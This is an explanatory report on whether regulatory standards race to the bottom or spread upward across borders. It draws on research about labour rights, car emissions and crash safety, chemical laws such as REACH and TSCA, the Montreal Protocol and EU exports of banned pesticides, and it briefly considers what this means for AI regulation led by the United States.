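The best-known international finding of a race to the bottom comes from Davies and Vadlamannati's *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), which studied competition for foreign investment among 135 countries over 17 years. It measured labor standards with an index, built by the political scientist Layna Mosley, of how far countries respect the rights to form unions, bargain and strike.

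Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) gave the details in an earlier working paper, which used a slightly larger sample of 148 countries. They weighted competitors by the size of their economies and estimated a δ of 0.41. A one-standard-deviation fall in other countries' standards was associated with a 3.8 percent fall in a country's own. The response was stronger in practices than in laws, which suggests governments compete by ignoring violations more than by repealing protections.

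The evidence that the race runs downward is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The study did not separate countries' responses to falling standards from their responses to rising ones. It inferred the direction from the overall fall in standards during the period. When it split the sample in half, countries with low standards responded to one another, while countries with higher standards responded to the low-standard group only weakly, by about 1.7 percent for a typical fall. The study found little of the classic race to the bottom, in which strict countries give up their standards to match lax ones.

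Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, designed a test to deal with several of these problems. They kept only the cases in which a country's competitors had got worse since the previous year. They weighted competitors by how similar their exports were and by how much they exported, so the test assumes that Cambodia's government watches China more closely than China's watches Cambodia. They used one time effect per five years instead of one per year. With 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, their estimate of δ was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. With 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, it was slightly negative. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

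These results do not strictly contradict those of Davies and Vadlamannati, because competing for export customers is different from competing for investors. But the disagreement shows how much the findings depend on who counts as a competitor. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no effect when they put the years of improvement back in. They got a weak positive result in one version with very broad product categories, but they reasonably regard it as unreliable because those categories treat an exporter of wood products as a close rival of an exporter of steel.

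Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. Im and McLaren (2021) argue that stronger labour rights may cost a country some foreign investment but can also shift income to local workers from the multinationals that still invest. A government may therefore want stronger rights as its economy opens up. Their preliminary tests found no strong evidence of an effect in either direction. In the model in their later paper, *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, opening to trade raises standards by making countries richer, while the effect of new countries joining the world economy depends on which countries a country competes with.

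These findings rest on an imperfect index of labour standards, which gives a country the same score for one violation of a given kind as for a thousand. The index also draws on published reports, so a country where unions can complain freely may look worse than one where they can't. Janz and Messerschmidt caution that such measures of collective rights do not show what happens to other standards, like workplace safety.

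### Customers instead of competitors

A country may also adjust to the standards of the places it sells to, which is how trading up works. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) tested this in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. It used the average labour score of each country's export markets, weighted by how much the country sold to each, in place of the average for its competitors. In 2002, for example, Turkey scored 12.75 for its labour laws, while its export markets, led by Germany, the United States and Britain, averaged 24.2.

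When a country's export markets had laws that were one point stricter, its own laws were 0.2 points stricter a year later and about 0.3 points stricter after three years. This effect is fairly large, since the standard deviation of the laws score was only 2.3. A country's total trade made no significant difference. The effect on practices was less than half as large and was statistically significant only after three years.

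The result is limited as evidence of cause because it relies heavily on comparing countries with each other, and countries that sell mostly to Germany may differ from countries that sell mostly to their neighbours in ways that the equation omits. When Greenhill and colleagues added country effects, they reported significant results only for a version that left out income and population.

Cambodia shows how such an influence could reach working practices, which an importing country usually cannot inspect at the border. Between 1999 and 2004 the United States let Cambodia export more textiles if it enforced its own labour laws, and ILO monitors checked the factories. Cambodia earned 80 percent of its export income from textiles and clothing, and researchers found that its factories largely, though not completely, respected union rights.

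Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, found a similar pattern for ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for how firms manage their effect on the environment. In 108 countries over seven years, trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if firms in their country's main export markets had already done so. ISO 14001 certifies a firm's management system and does not limit its pollution, so the finding does not show that trade reduced pollution.

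Developing countries in these years sold mostly to richer countries with stronger protections. Greenhill and colleagues acknowledge that importing countries with weak standards could instead lead exporters to lower theirs.

### Stuck at the bottom

Gareth Porter argued in 1999 that competition keeps poorer countries "stuck at the bottom" rather than dragging strict, rich countries down. Each poorer country fears losing business to the others if it raises or enforces its pollution rules. *Stuck In the Mud?*, a Nautilus Institute paper, makes a related argument about all countries, that competition may even improve their environmental policy on average, but too slowly for development to become sustainable.

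Davies and Vadlamannati's finding that low-standard countries respond mainly to each other fits Porter's account fairly well, but the standard regression is badly suited to testing that account. If twenty poor countries kept their standards at the same low level for twenty years because each feared competition from the others, the country effects would absorb the whole pattern. The regression would show no race, even though the harm would be just as real.

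Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for a race to the bottom indirectly. If fear of competitors keeps a country from raising its standards, it should raise them when its competitors do. They found no sign that countries did this. Their test can only detect the effect where some competitors raise their standards, so it would miss a group of countries that are all holding each other back.

The evidence is easier to see among American states. Many have passed "no more stringent" laws, which don't lower existing standards but forbid state environmental agencies to set stricter pollution limits than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) used the timing and breadth of these laws to show that economic competition between states caused the laws to spread.

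### One dominant country

These studies mostly estimate how governments respond to many competitors, with each government facing its own set of rivals. The question about AI concerns one country that is home to most of the leading companies, and the standard test does not work in that case. If every other government is watching the United States, they all have the same competitor average in any given year, which is the American score. The year effect absorbs that average completely, so δ cannot be estimated. Without year effects, the researcher is comparing a few years before and after American policy changed, and anything else that happened in those years, such as a new generation of models, could explain the difference.

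A better design would compare countries that are more exposed with those that are less exposed. If the United States repealed a rule, a researcher could check whether countries with large AI industries then weakened their own rules more than countries with almost none. This comparison would still work with year effects included, but it would miss any influence that affected all countries equally. Countries with large AI industries may also be changing their rules for unrelated reasons. Reverse causation would be less of a worry, since a small country's rules have little effect on American law.

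Prakash and Potoski (2007), in *Investing Up*, studied whether multinationals carry environmental practices from their home countries to the countries where they operate. Such a study needs firms from many home countries with different practices. The leading American AI companies share one home country, so researchers cannot compare them with each other to learn how that country affects their conduct abroad.

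The size of the estimates does not carry over well either. When Ohio and Indiana compete for a factory, either could win it. A government in London or Seoul faces companies already based in the country with the weaker national rules, and may worry more about losing access to their products than about losing their factories. In the labour studies, the countries with weak standards were mostly poor, so a small response to them is weak evidence of how governments respond to a rich and powerful country with weak rules. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi built into their weights the assumption that governments pay more attention to large exporters, but did not test it. Studies that follow particular rules over time, as researchers have done for car emissions and bank capital, provide more useful evidence about the effects of a dominant country.

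## Have car standards moved up or down across borders?

Limits on exhaust fumes have mostly tightened since the 1970s, partly because carmakers wanted to sell in stricter foreign markets. American and European crash rules, however, stayed separate for decades, and carmakers sold less safe versions of the same models in countries that allowed it. Since 2025 the United States has been scrapping some of its vehicle rules, so other governments have had to decide whether to follow.

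### California and the other states

California's efforts to control smog date from 1947, when Governor Earl Warren signed a law authorising counties to form air pollution control districts, according to the consultancy MJB&A (2018). The state set tailpipe limits in 1966, before the federal government had any. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits for new cars but let California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's limits, provided they copy them exactly, so a carmaker never has to build more than two versions of a car for the American market, one to federal limits and one to California's.

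More than a dozen states have adopted at least part of California's car rules. When north-eastern states began to do so in the 1990s, carmakers offered to sell cleaner cars nationwide if those states held off. The carmakers seem to have preferred making one strict version of their cars to making two different ones, but they also wanted to keep California's electric-car quota out of the north-east. New York and Massachusetts turned the offer down.

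That quota dates from 1990. It required zero-emission cars to make up 4.5 percent of a company's sales by 2018 and 22 percent by 2025, according to the clean-transport research group ICCT (2017). Companies can buy credits from others that beat the target, and Tesla, which sells only electric cars, made substantial profits from selling them. ICCT considers it no coincidence that Tesla comes from California. Silicon Valley's engineers and investors presumably mattered too, but the quota gave one large carmaker a reason to defend strict rules.

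California's influence seems to be much weaker outside cars. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied what states' industries spent on controlling all kinds of pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. For cars, federal law lets other states adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones.

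### How the limits spread abroad

Foreign carmakers selling in the United States had to meet federal standards as well as California's. The Clean Air Act of 1970 called for a 90 percent cut in the main exhaust pollutants from new cars. The technology was not ready, and the United States postponed the full limits until 1983. Japan, which exported cars to the United States, had comparable limits in force by 1978 (Saikawa 2013, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*). Germany and Britain, Europe's two big car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal, so Europe adopted weaker limits.

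Germany tried again in the 1980s, after acid rain had alarmed its voters, and pressed the European Community to tighten its rules. German carmakers were already building cleaner cars for American customers, so stricter European limits would give them an advantage over their European rivals. Euro 1, the first of the modern "Euro" limits, took effect in 1992.

Euro 1 and its American and Japanese equivalents all required catalytic converters, which remove most of the pollutants from a car's exhaust. Only the United States and Japan had adopted limits this strict by 1976. Saikawa counted 46 countries with such limits in 2000 and 67 in 2009, 36 of them developing countries, although no treaty required countries to adopt them. Europe had rejected the American limits in the 1970s, but most developing countries later copied its series of standards.

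### Exports, investment and imports

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, tested whether trade explains this. They graded the emission limits for new petrol cars in up to 147 developing countries in 2008, from 0 (weaker than Euro 1) to 4 (equal to Euro 4). For each country, they measured how strict the limits were in the countries that bought its cars and parts, weighting each buyer by the value of its purchases.

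In a sample of 112 countries, a rise of one standard deviation in the export measure went with 90.2 percent higher odds of having limits one step stricter, such as Euro 2 instead of Euro 1. For a country that otherwise had an even chance of having the stricter limits, that would mean a chance of about 66 percent. The export result also held in a more demanding test, in which Perkins and Neumayer followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and controlled for permanent differences between them and for shocks common to all.

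The evidence for an effect of foreign investment is weaker. In the 2008 comparison, a one-standard-deviation rise in foreign investment in a country's car industry was associated with 44.7 percent higher odds of a stricter step. The result lost statistical significance when Perkins and Neumayer controlled for the country's general openness to trade and investment, and it did not appear in the data for 1993 to 2008. They blame the weak results on poor data, since they had to fill many gaps with zeros.

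Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental standards as a strategy of international technology transfer*, found that car investment has a strong effect on the adoption of emissions limits. They argue that developing countries use strict limits to force foreign carmakers to supply newer technology. Patent data offer some support for this. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, estimated that tightening limits by one Euro step raises the inflow of foreign patents on emissions control by about 14 percent. Investment may therefore lead to strict limits partly because governments expect newer technology in return.

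Perkins and Neumayer did not test imports, so their study cannot show whether a country that imports its cars adopts the exporting countries' limits. Bangladesh and Nepal have adopted strict limits despite having almost no car industry, so export pressure can hardly be the reason.

Their export measure also has a weakness, because it uses the value of exports, which rises when a country sells more cars even if its customers' rules stay the same. A country with a growing car industry may tighten its limits for other reasons, such as worse traffic fumes or having more engineers and inspectors. The controls for income and the number of cars on the road only partly account for this.

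### Why exporters adopted the limits

Saikawa studied an earlier step, the year a country first adopted limits at least as strict as Euro 1 or its equivalents. The data cover 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. In any given year, only about 1 percent of the countries without such limits adopted them.

Pressure from both customers and competitors mattered. If the share of a country's car exports going to countries with strict limits rose by 10 percentage points, its odds of adopting them the next year rose by about a fifth. Countries with few export markets and a small share of each were also more likely to adopt strict limits. Saikawa's explanation is that their carmakers needed to stand out, and a catalytic converter showed foreign buyers that a little-known company could build a good car. In a race to the bottom, these countries should have been the most reluctant to add costs.

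Foreign aid made no significant difference, and neither did carbon dioxide from transport, which Saikawa used as a stand-in for local air pollution. Countries that belonged to more international environmental organisations were more likely to adopt the limits, so learning from other governments may also have contributed.

The statistical analysis treats European, American and Japanese limits as equivalent, so it cannot explain why most countries chose the European ones. China's history helps explain that choice. Until the early 1990s, its carmakers sold almost entirely at home. As their exports grew and more foreign markets set limits, companies that already had the technology lobbied Beijing to adopt the European rules. Saikawa learned this from 41 interviews with managers, researchers, officials and professors. The government wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry, and it adopted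 the European limits in 2000 over strong opposition from domestic firms.

Saikawa also asked whether adopting strict limits increased car exports. When both the exporting and the importing country had strict limits, exports between them were much higher than when only the exporter did. Saikawa puts the difference at 120 percent, although the published coefficients imply about 98 percent. This difference did not appear for lower-middle-income countries, whose exports rose more than tenfold after adoption whether or not the importing country had strict limits. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it probably reflects rapid industrial growth in the few such countries that adopted the limits by 2000.

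### Strict on paper

Both studies record legal requirements, which can differ from cars' actual emissions. In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe, where national authorities had approved them as meeting EU limits.

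Approval from any one member state was valid throughout the EU, so a carmaker could choose which national authority approved its cars, and the authorities relied on laboratory tests. The EU has since added road tests and given the European Commission power to check cars and fine manufacturers. European limits had spread to dozens of countries before these changes, but American regulators were the ones who exposed how badly Europe was enforcing them.

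### Crash safety: two systems

Since 1966, American law has required carmakers to certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some of the cars, tests them and can order a recall. Europe uses type approval, in which a public authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. Under a UN agreement of 1958, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals. Most large car markets outside North America now use these regulations.

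The United States never joined the 1958 agreement. Its government issues no approvals to exchange, and joining would have meant accepting foreign ones. In 1998 it signed a second agreement with the EU, Japan and others, under which governments write common technical rules and each decides how to put them into its own law. The two systems have since moved closer on some tests, but a car approved in Europe still needs separate certification for the United States.

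American and European rules are also strict about different things. American crash tests include dummies without seat belts, because many Americans did not wear them when regulators wrote the rules. European rules limit the injuries a car may cause to a pedestrian's head and legs, which American rules do not. A car that meets one set of rules may not meet the other, so there is no single strictest standard for carmakers to apply everywhere. Both markets are also big enough to cover the cost of making separate versions of a car. Negotiators tried to bring the rules together in the transatlantic trade talks that began in 2013, but the talks stalled in 2016 without a deal.

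### The same car without airbags

Outside these two markets, many countries had weak crash rules or none, and carmakers used this to sell less safe cars there. In 2014, Global NCAP, a charity that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings, tested five popular small cars in India. The basic versions had no airbags and all got zero stars. One was the Volkswagen Polo, which had airbags as standard in Europe. Volkswagen then withdrew the version without airbags, and the Polo with two airbags got four stars.

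In 2016 Global NCAP, its sister programme Latin NCAP and an American insurers' institute crashed a Nissan Tsuru, a cheap saloon for Mexican buyers, into a Nissan Versa saloon for the American market. Nissan built both in Mexico. The Tsuru had no airbags, and its driver would probably have died, while the Versa's driver would probably have walked away. Just before the test, Nissan had announced that it would stop making the Tsuru in 2017.

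Leaving out an airbag saves money on every car and requires little redesign, so making a version without one costs the maker almost nothing. Engines cost more to develop, which helps explain why emissions rules spread more widely. But Perkins and Neumayer note that carmakers usually adjust catalytic converters to each country's limits, because more efficient ones cost much more, and may then use the same basic engine everywhere.

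The crash tests embarrassed carmakers and gave campaigners evidence to show governments, though they had no legal force. India began requiring crash tests for new models in 2017. Strict rules in Europe and the United States had shown that safer versions were possible, but Indian buyers reliably got them only when their government acted or a carmaker feared bad publicity.

### When the United States retreats

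In June 2025 Donald Trump signed resolutions from Congress that revoked three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. States that had copied the rules lost them too, since they can copy only what California may enforce. California and ten other states sued the same day. In July Congress cut the fines for missing federal fuel-economy targets to zero. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed all federal greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles.

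Saikawa wrote in 2013 that no country had ever rescinded its emission standards for cars. That remark concerned long-regulated pollutants such as carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the United States kept its limits on those when it repealed its carbon dioxide limits for cars in 2026. The repeal is the clearest example so far of a big car market abandoning its limits on carbon dioxide.

Two close trading partners of the United States loosened their climate rules for cars during the same period. Britain relaxed its yearly quotas for electric cars in April 2025, days after the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported cars, but kept its 2030 date for ending sales of new petrol-only cars. Canada suspended its 2026 quota that September, and in February 2026 it said it would replace the quota with tighter limits on average emissions. Both governments pointed to the tariffs and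 the strain on their carmakers, so American trade policy probably influenced them more than American pollution rules did. The two influences are hard to separate in Canada because its factories build cars mainly for American buyers.

### The EU-US statement

The clearest American pressure on foreign car standards has come through trade deals. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. It provided for a cut in the American tariff on European cars from 27.5 percent to 15 percent. That year Japan also agreed to accept cars certified under American safety rules without further tests, and South Korea agreed to lift its cap of 50,000 such cars a year per manufacturer.

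Mutual recognition can lower safety without any government weakening a rule. If Europe accepted American standards in full, a company could sell a pickup truck there that nobody had tested for pedestrian safety. European road safety groups object to full recognition for this reason. Some European carmakers like it because they also build cars in the United States and would save the cost of making a second version. Chinese competition has little to do with this proposal.

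The statement set no date, named no specific rules and did not change European law. A mass-market model still needs type approval, although small numbers of American pickups already enter Europe through a looser procedure that approves vehicles one at a time.

Europe and the United States have made more progress on driverless vehicles, which neither had fully regulated. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety procedures audited, run credible tests, present evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it on the road. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States have all endorsed the rules, according to the UN official quoted in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless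 vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Each government can still decide how to apply them, and the agreement does not oblige Europe to accept America's older crash standards.

### Europe's 2035 target

In 2023 the EU decided that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which would in effect end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. It has since been retreating from that rule. The table shows how far average emissions from new vehicles must fall from 2021 levels.

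| | Cars, 2035 | Vans, 2030 | Vans, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Commission proposal, December 2025 | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Parliament committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | 35% | 80% |

The first change, to nearer targets, came in May 2025, when the European Parliament voted 458 to 101 to let carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027 instead of meeting a target each year. Its *CO2 emissions* press release gives rapid technological change and increasing competition as the reasons. The Commission had announced the plan in early March, before the American tariff on cars and months before the joint statement, so neither can have prompted it.

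The December 2025 proposal came after the American rollbacks, but Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), a Chinese financial news agency, attributes it to growing demands from carmakers and European governments, particularly Germany and Italy. The proposal would let carmakers offset the remaining 10 percent with credits for low-carbon steel or renewable fuels, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*. The joint statement with the United States does not mention the 2035 target.

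In June 2026, seven EU countries urged Brussels to keep its car emission rules (Euronews, *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules*, 2026). France and Germany then agreed a joint position to ease the rules further (Vimal, *France, Germany seek to ease proposed EU vehicle emissions requirements*, 2026). On 4 November, the Parliament's environment committee went further than their compromise, voting 48 to 30 for a draft that cuts the car target to 87.5 percent and allows steel credits to cover another 7.5 points (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Euronews attributes the vote to heavy pressure from the car industry and EU governments (*MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets*, 2026). A month later, it described new plans to scrap the duty to offset the remaining 10 percent (*EU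 moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push*, 2026). None of this is law yet, because the full Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text.

Chinese carmakers threaten European ones because they are good at making cheap electric cars, so a strict European emissions target would help the Chinese companies. That is not the kind of competition a race to the bottom predicts. European carmakers want more time to sell the petrol cars and hybrids they still make well. The committee's draft would also count a small electric car made in the EU as 1.4 cars when working out a company's average emissions, but a car imported from China would not get this bonus.

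American policy may still have contributed indirectly. European carmakers sell many cars in the United States, and weaker rules there reduce demand for electric models, leaving fewer sales over which to spread development costs. That would make the European target more expensive to meet. But European industry had its own strong reasons to fight the target, as did governments worried about energy costs and slow sales of electric cars, and Europe began retreating from it before the United States scrapped its rules.

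## Have strict chemical rules travelled further than weak ones?

Since 2007, strict chemical rules have spread further than weak ones, at least in written law. That year the EU began requiring companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sell, while the United States kept a 1976 law that left it to the government to prove that a chemical was dangerous. South Korea, Turkey and several other countries have since written laws that resemble the European one. The United States rewrote its law in 2016 without adopting the EU's data requirement, and the EU still lets companies export pesticides that its own farmers may not use.

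### Who has to prove what

The EU law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Anyone who makes a chemical in the EU or imports one must find out how hazardous it is and enter the results in a central database (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The duty starts at one tonne of a substance a year, and larger quantities require more tests. A company may not sell a substance it has not registered, a principle known as "no data, no market". Importers have the same duties as European factories, so the EU can enforce REACH against foreign chemicals as it would a product standard.

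Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, after a series of chemical accidents and scandals. Lawmakers wanted to control chemicals before they became pollution (Bergeson and Engler 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety*). But about 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without review (Schmidt 2016, *TSCA 2.0*). To order tests on one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, and the agency often lacked the data to do so. In the law's first 32 years the EPA required testing for only about 200 chemicals, according to Denison, a scientist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund.

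Restricting a chemical was even harder. In 1989 the EPA tried to ban products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer. Industry sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. The EPA did not appeal and never attempted another comprehensive ban under the old law.

| | TSCA, 1976 | REACH, 2007 | TSCA after 2016 |
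|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies safety data | Companies, if the EPA first shows a possible risk | Every maker or importer, from one tonne a year | Companies, when the EPA orders it |
| Chemicals already on sale | Stayed on sale without review | Companies had to register them in stages, up to 2018 | The EPA reviews them in order of priority |
| Test for restricting a chemical | Unreasonable risk, and the least burdensome remedy | Unacceptable risk | Unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost |

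### Laws modelled on REACH

While the EU was drafting REACH, the administration of George W. Bush lobbied European governments against it on behalf of American exporters, who expected high testing costs. The EU adopted REACH anyway in December 2006, after reducing the data it required on substances sold in small quantities. European chemical companies had also demanded those reductions, so it is hard to say how much the American lobbying contributed.

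South Korea's parliament passed its own version, nicknamed K-REACH, on 30 April 2013. It requires companies to register new and existing chemicals, and its structure is very similar to the European law's, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Public pressure gets the job done* (2013). The group credits pressure from the Korean public for the law. In 2011 officials had linked disinfectants sold for household humidifiers to fatal lung disease, and in 2012 a leak of hydrofluoric acid killed five workers in Gumi. The government also worried about its exporters' competitiveness. South Korea would probably have tightened its rules in those years even without REACH, but the law would have looked different.

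South Korea's K-REACH was stricter than the EU's REACH in one respect, because companies had to register new substances from 0.1 tonnes a year. In 2024 South Korea raised that threshold to one tonne, the same as the EU's, after industry complained that the rule put it at a disadvantage. The level playing field argument succeeded, but the laxer rule was the EU's, not the United States'.

Turkey copied REACH more closely. Its regulation, KKDİK, names the EU law as its legal basis and uses the same one-tonne threshold, according to *Key Elements of KKDİK*, a summary by the Turkish consultancy CRAD. Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and shares a customs union with the EU, and its government lists *Technical Assistance to conduct Chemical Safety Assessments* among its projects for joining. Turkey therefore copied REACH mainly because it was obliged to align with EU law, and exporters had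 little need to lobby for it.

Turkey issued the regulation in 2017 and has repeatedly extended the deadlines. EcoMundo's *KKDIK* (2026), a guide for companies, gives 30 September 2026 as the deadline for at least a temporary registration. Full registration of the highest-volume substances is due at the end of 2026, and other substances have later deadlines.

Japan also revised its law in 2009, partly in response to REACH. China's 2010 rules, often called "China REACH", applied only to new chemicals. Before REACH, several Asian countries had laws closer to the American one, which reviewed new chemicals and mostly left existing ones alone.

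Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, tested what the countries that followed REACH most closely had in common. Pressure to compete in export markets and communication between countries both predicted closer alignment, while shared membership in international institutions made no significant difference. Because the method relies partly on comparing countries, South Korea, which sells a lot to Europe and has frequent contact with its regulators, counts as support for both findings even if the humidifier deaths had more influence on its rules.

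A working paper by Thakur deals better with this problem, although it covers regulations of all kinds. It uses only the part of a country's exports that outside influences predict. When the share of a country's exports that complied with a foreign regulation rose by one standard deviation, the country became more likely to adopt that regulation, but the increase was modest, at about 6 to 12 percent of the average adoption rate. The evidence for an effect of imports was weaker.

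### What companies changed

A separate EU law led to the clearest case of companies reformulating products worldwide. In 2006 it banned lead and several other substances from most new electronics. Manufacturers switched to lead-free solder for most customers, not just Europeans, because it was expensive to run a second production line and keep lead out of the first.

REACH registration has less effect on products because it requires companies to submit information about a substance rather than change it. Even when the EU restricts a chemical, a company can remove it from products sold in Europe and keep it in those sold in Texas, if making two versions is cheap.

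The information can be reused, however. A toxicity test gives the same result in South Korea as in Europe, so a company that has paid for one under REACH can meet much of a similar Korean requirement at little extra cost. It therefore has a reason to prefer a foreign law that resembles REACH to an unfamiliar one. The EU also publishes much of the data online, so regulators in countries with weaker laws can consult it without forcing companies to run the tests.

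A country that copies REACH may not be able to reuse the data behind it. Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, but lost access to the full European database. Companies own the test data they submitted, and others must pay to use it. The British government estimated that registering the same chemicals again would cost industry about £2 billion, and it postponed the deadlines.

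### The American reform of 2016

Heyen (2013), in *REACH hardly reaching into US chemicals regulation reform*, found that American chemical companies did not ask Congress for something like REACH, as they should have if strict rules spread through exporters. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and others had proposed reforms since 2005, and the industry opposed all the earlier bills as going too far. It wanted the government to collect extra data only on chemicals already identified as priorities. The industry did support a bill that Lautenberg introduced with the Republican David Vitter in May 2013, but that bill did not move the burden of proof to producers or set a minimum data requirement for all chemicals.

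Rules in American states had more influence. The federal law was barely working, so states had begun to pass their own. Washington State, for example, banned flame retardants that disrupt thyroid hormones. A lawyer quoted by Schmidt said it was very hard for companies to sell a product in fifty states under ten different state laws. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, the industry's own account, cites state laws, declining public confidence in the EPA and pressure from customers to drop certain products as reasons for the amendments. The EU may have contributed to the customer pressure, since retailers can consult its lists of dangerous chemicals, but the trade group does not mention the EU.

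The Lautenberg Act, signed in June 2016, let the EPA order tests without first showing a risk, removed the requirement that it choose the "least burdensome" restrictions, and told it to review existing chemicals. In return, industry got limits on state laws. States kept the rules they had adopted before 22 April 2016, but generally cannot restrict uses that the EPA has found not to pose an unreasonable risk. Strict states therefore helped to raise the federal standard but lost some of their power to go further.

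Botos, Graham and Illés (2019), in *Industrial chemical regulation in the European Union and the United States*, compared the reformed American law with REACH and concluded that the EU's attempt to export its model had failed. The American law left risk assessment to the government and generally demanded less of industry. They also found that American courts punish companies more heavily for injuries caused by chemicals, so protection may differ less than the statutes do. The 2013 bill did show one European influence, as it would have required the EPA to consider data that companies had already submitted elsewhere.

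### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better example of American companies supporting rules abroad. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all of them. The EPA used TSCA for the ban, and Perkins Coie's *Implications of New Lautenberg Act's Sweeping Changes* lists CFCs as one of only five chemicals that the agency banned in the law's first 40 years. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community settled for a 30 percent cut.

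The ban alone did not lead American producers to support a global limit, even though one would have held their foreign rivals to the same rules. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit other uses of CFCs, DuPont, the world's largest producer, joined other producers and users in an alliance to oppose the plan. DuPont also stopped most of its research on substitutes. The alliance endorsed international limits only in September 1986, eight years after the ban.

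By then British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An environmental group had sued the EPA, which had to accept a timetable for deciding on further rules, and senators were preparing bills to cut CFCs at home. American companies therefore expected strict new rules that might not apply to their European competitors, whereas a treaty would apply to both. DuPont also said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, since they would cost much more than CFCs.

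ICI in Britain and Atochem in France faced no comparable threat at home, and they and their governments resisted deep cuts for longer. This suggests that the prospect of rules at home mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because European producers also exported more of their output, and some Europeans suspected that the Americans already had substitutes ready to sell.

American industry also gave American negotiators only limited support. It wanted to slow the growth of CFCs, while the negotiators asked for an eventual cut of up to 95 percent. The final treaty required countries to halve their use by the end of the century. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Governments later strengthened the treaty into a full phase-out.

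The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country could not easily attract CFC producers by staying out. That made strict rules safer for each government to adopt.

The companies' change of position depended on a credible threat of strict rules at home. Without one, DuPont would have had much less reason to want strict rules abroad. Weak regulation at home can therefore deprive foreign governments of a powerful ally, even if it doesn't push them to weaken their own rules.

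### Banned at home, sold abroad

The EU's strict pesticide rules forbid the use of some products on European farms but still allow companies to make them in the EU and sell them abroad. In 2024 companies notified the authorities of plans to export nearly 122,000 tonnes of these banned pesticides, according to Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism project, obtained the documents through freedom of information requests.

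| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned pesticides notified for export from the EU (tonnes) | 81,000 | 122,000 |
| Number of different pesticides | 41 | 75 |
| Notified from Germany (tonnes) | About 8,000 | Over 50,000 |

These are companies' own estimates before shipping, so actual exports may differ. The 2018 total also includes Britain, then the largest exporter, and without Britain the EU's total more than doubled. But much of the increase came from a change in what was counted. The EU banned dozens of pesticides after 2018, and existing exports of them then began to count as exports of banned products. The weedkiller glufosinate, which the EU banned in 2018 after finding that it damaged fertility, accounts for much of Germany's increase.

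The pesticides banned in the EU went to 93 countries, about three-quarters of them low- or middle-income. Companies planned to ship more than 8,500 tonnes of mancozeb, a fungicide that can harm unborn babies, to 59 countries, according to Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises* (2025). But the biggest single buyer was the United States, which allows many pesticides that Europe does not. Weak American rules gave European factories a reason to keep making these products, but did not lead Europe to allow them on its own fields.

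The main international safeguard is the Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004. Governments agree on a list of hazardous chemicals, and each country states whether it will accept imports of each one. Exporting governments must make their companies follow those decisions. If a chemical is not on the list but the exporting country has banned it, that country must notify the importing government before the first shipment each year. The export documents come from the EU's own, stricter version of these rules.

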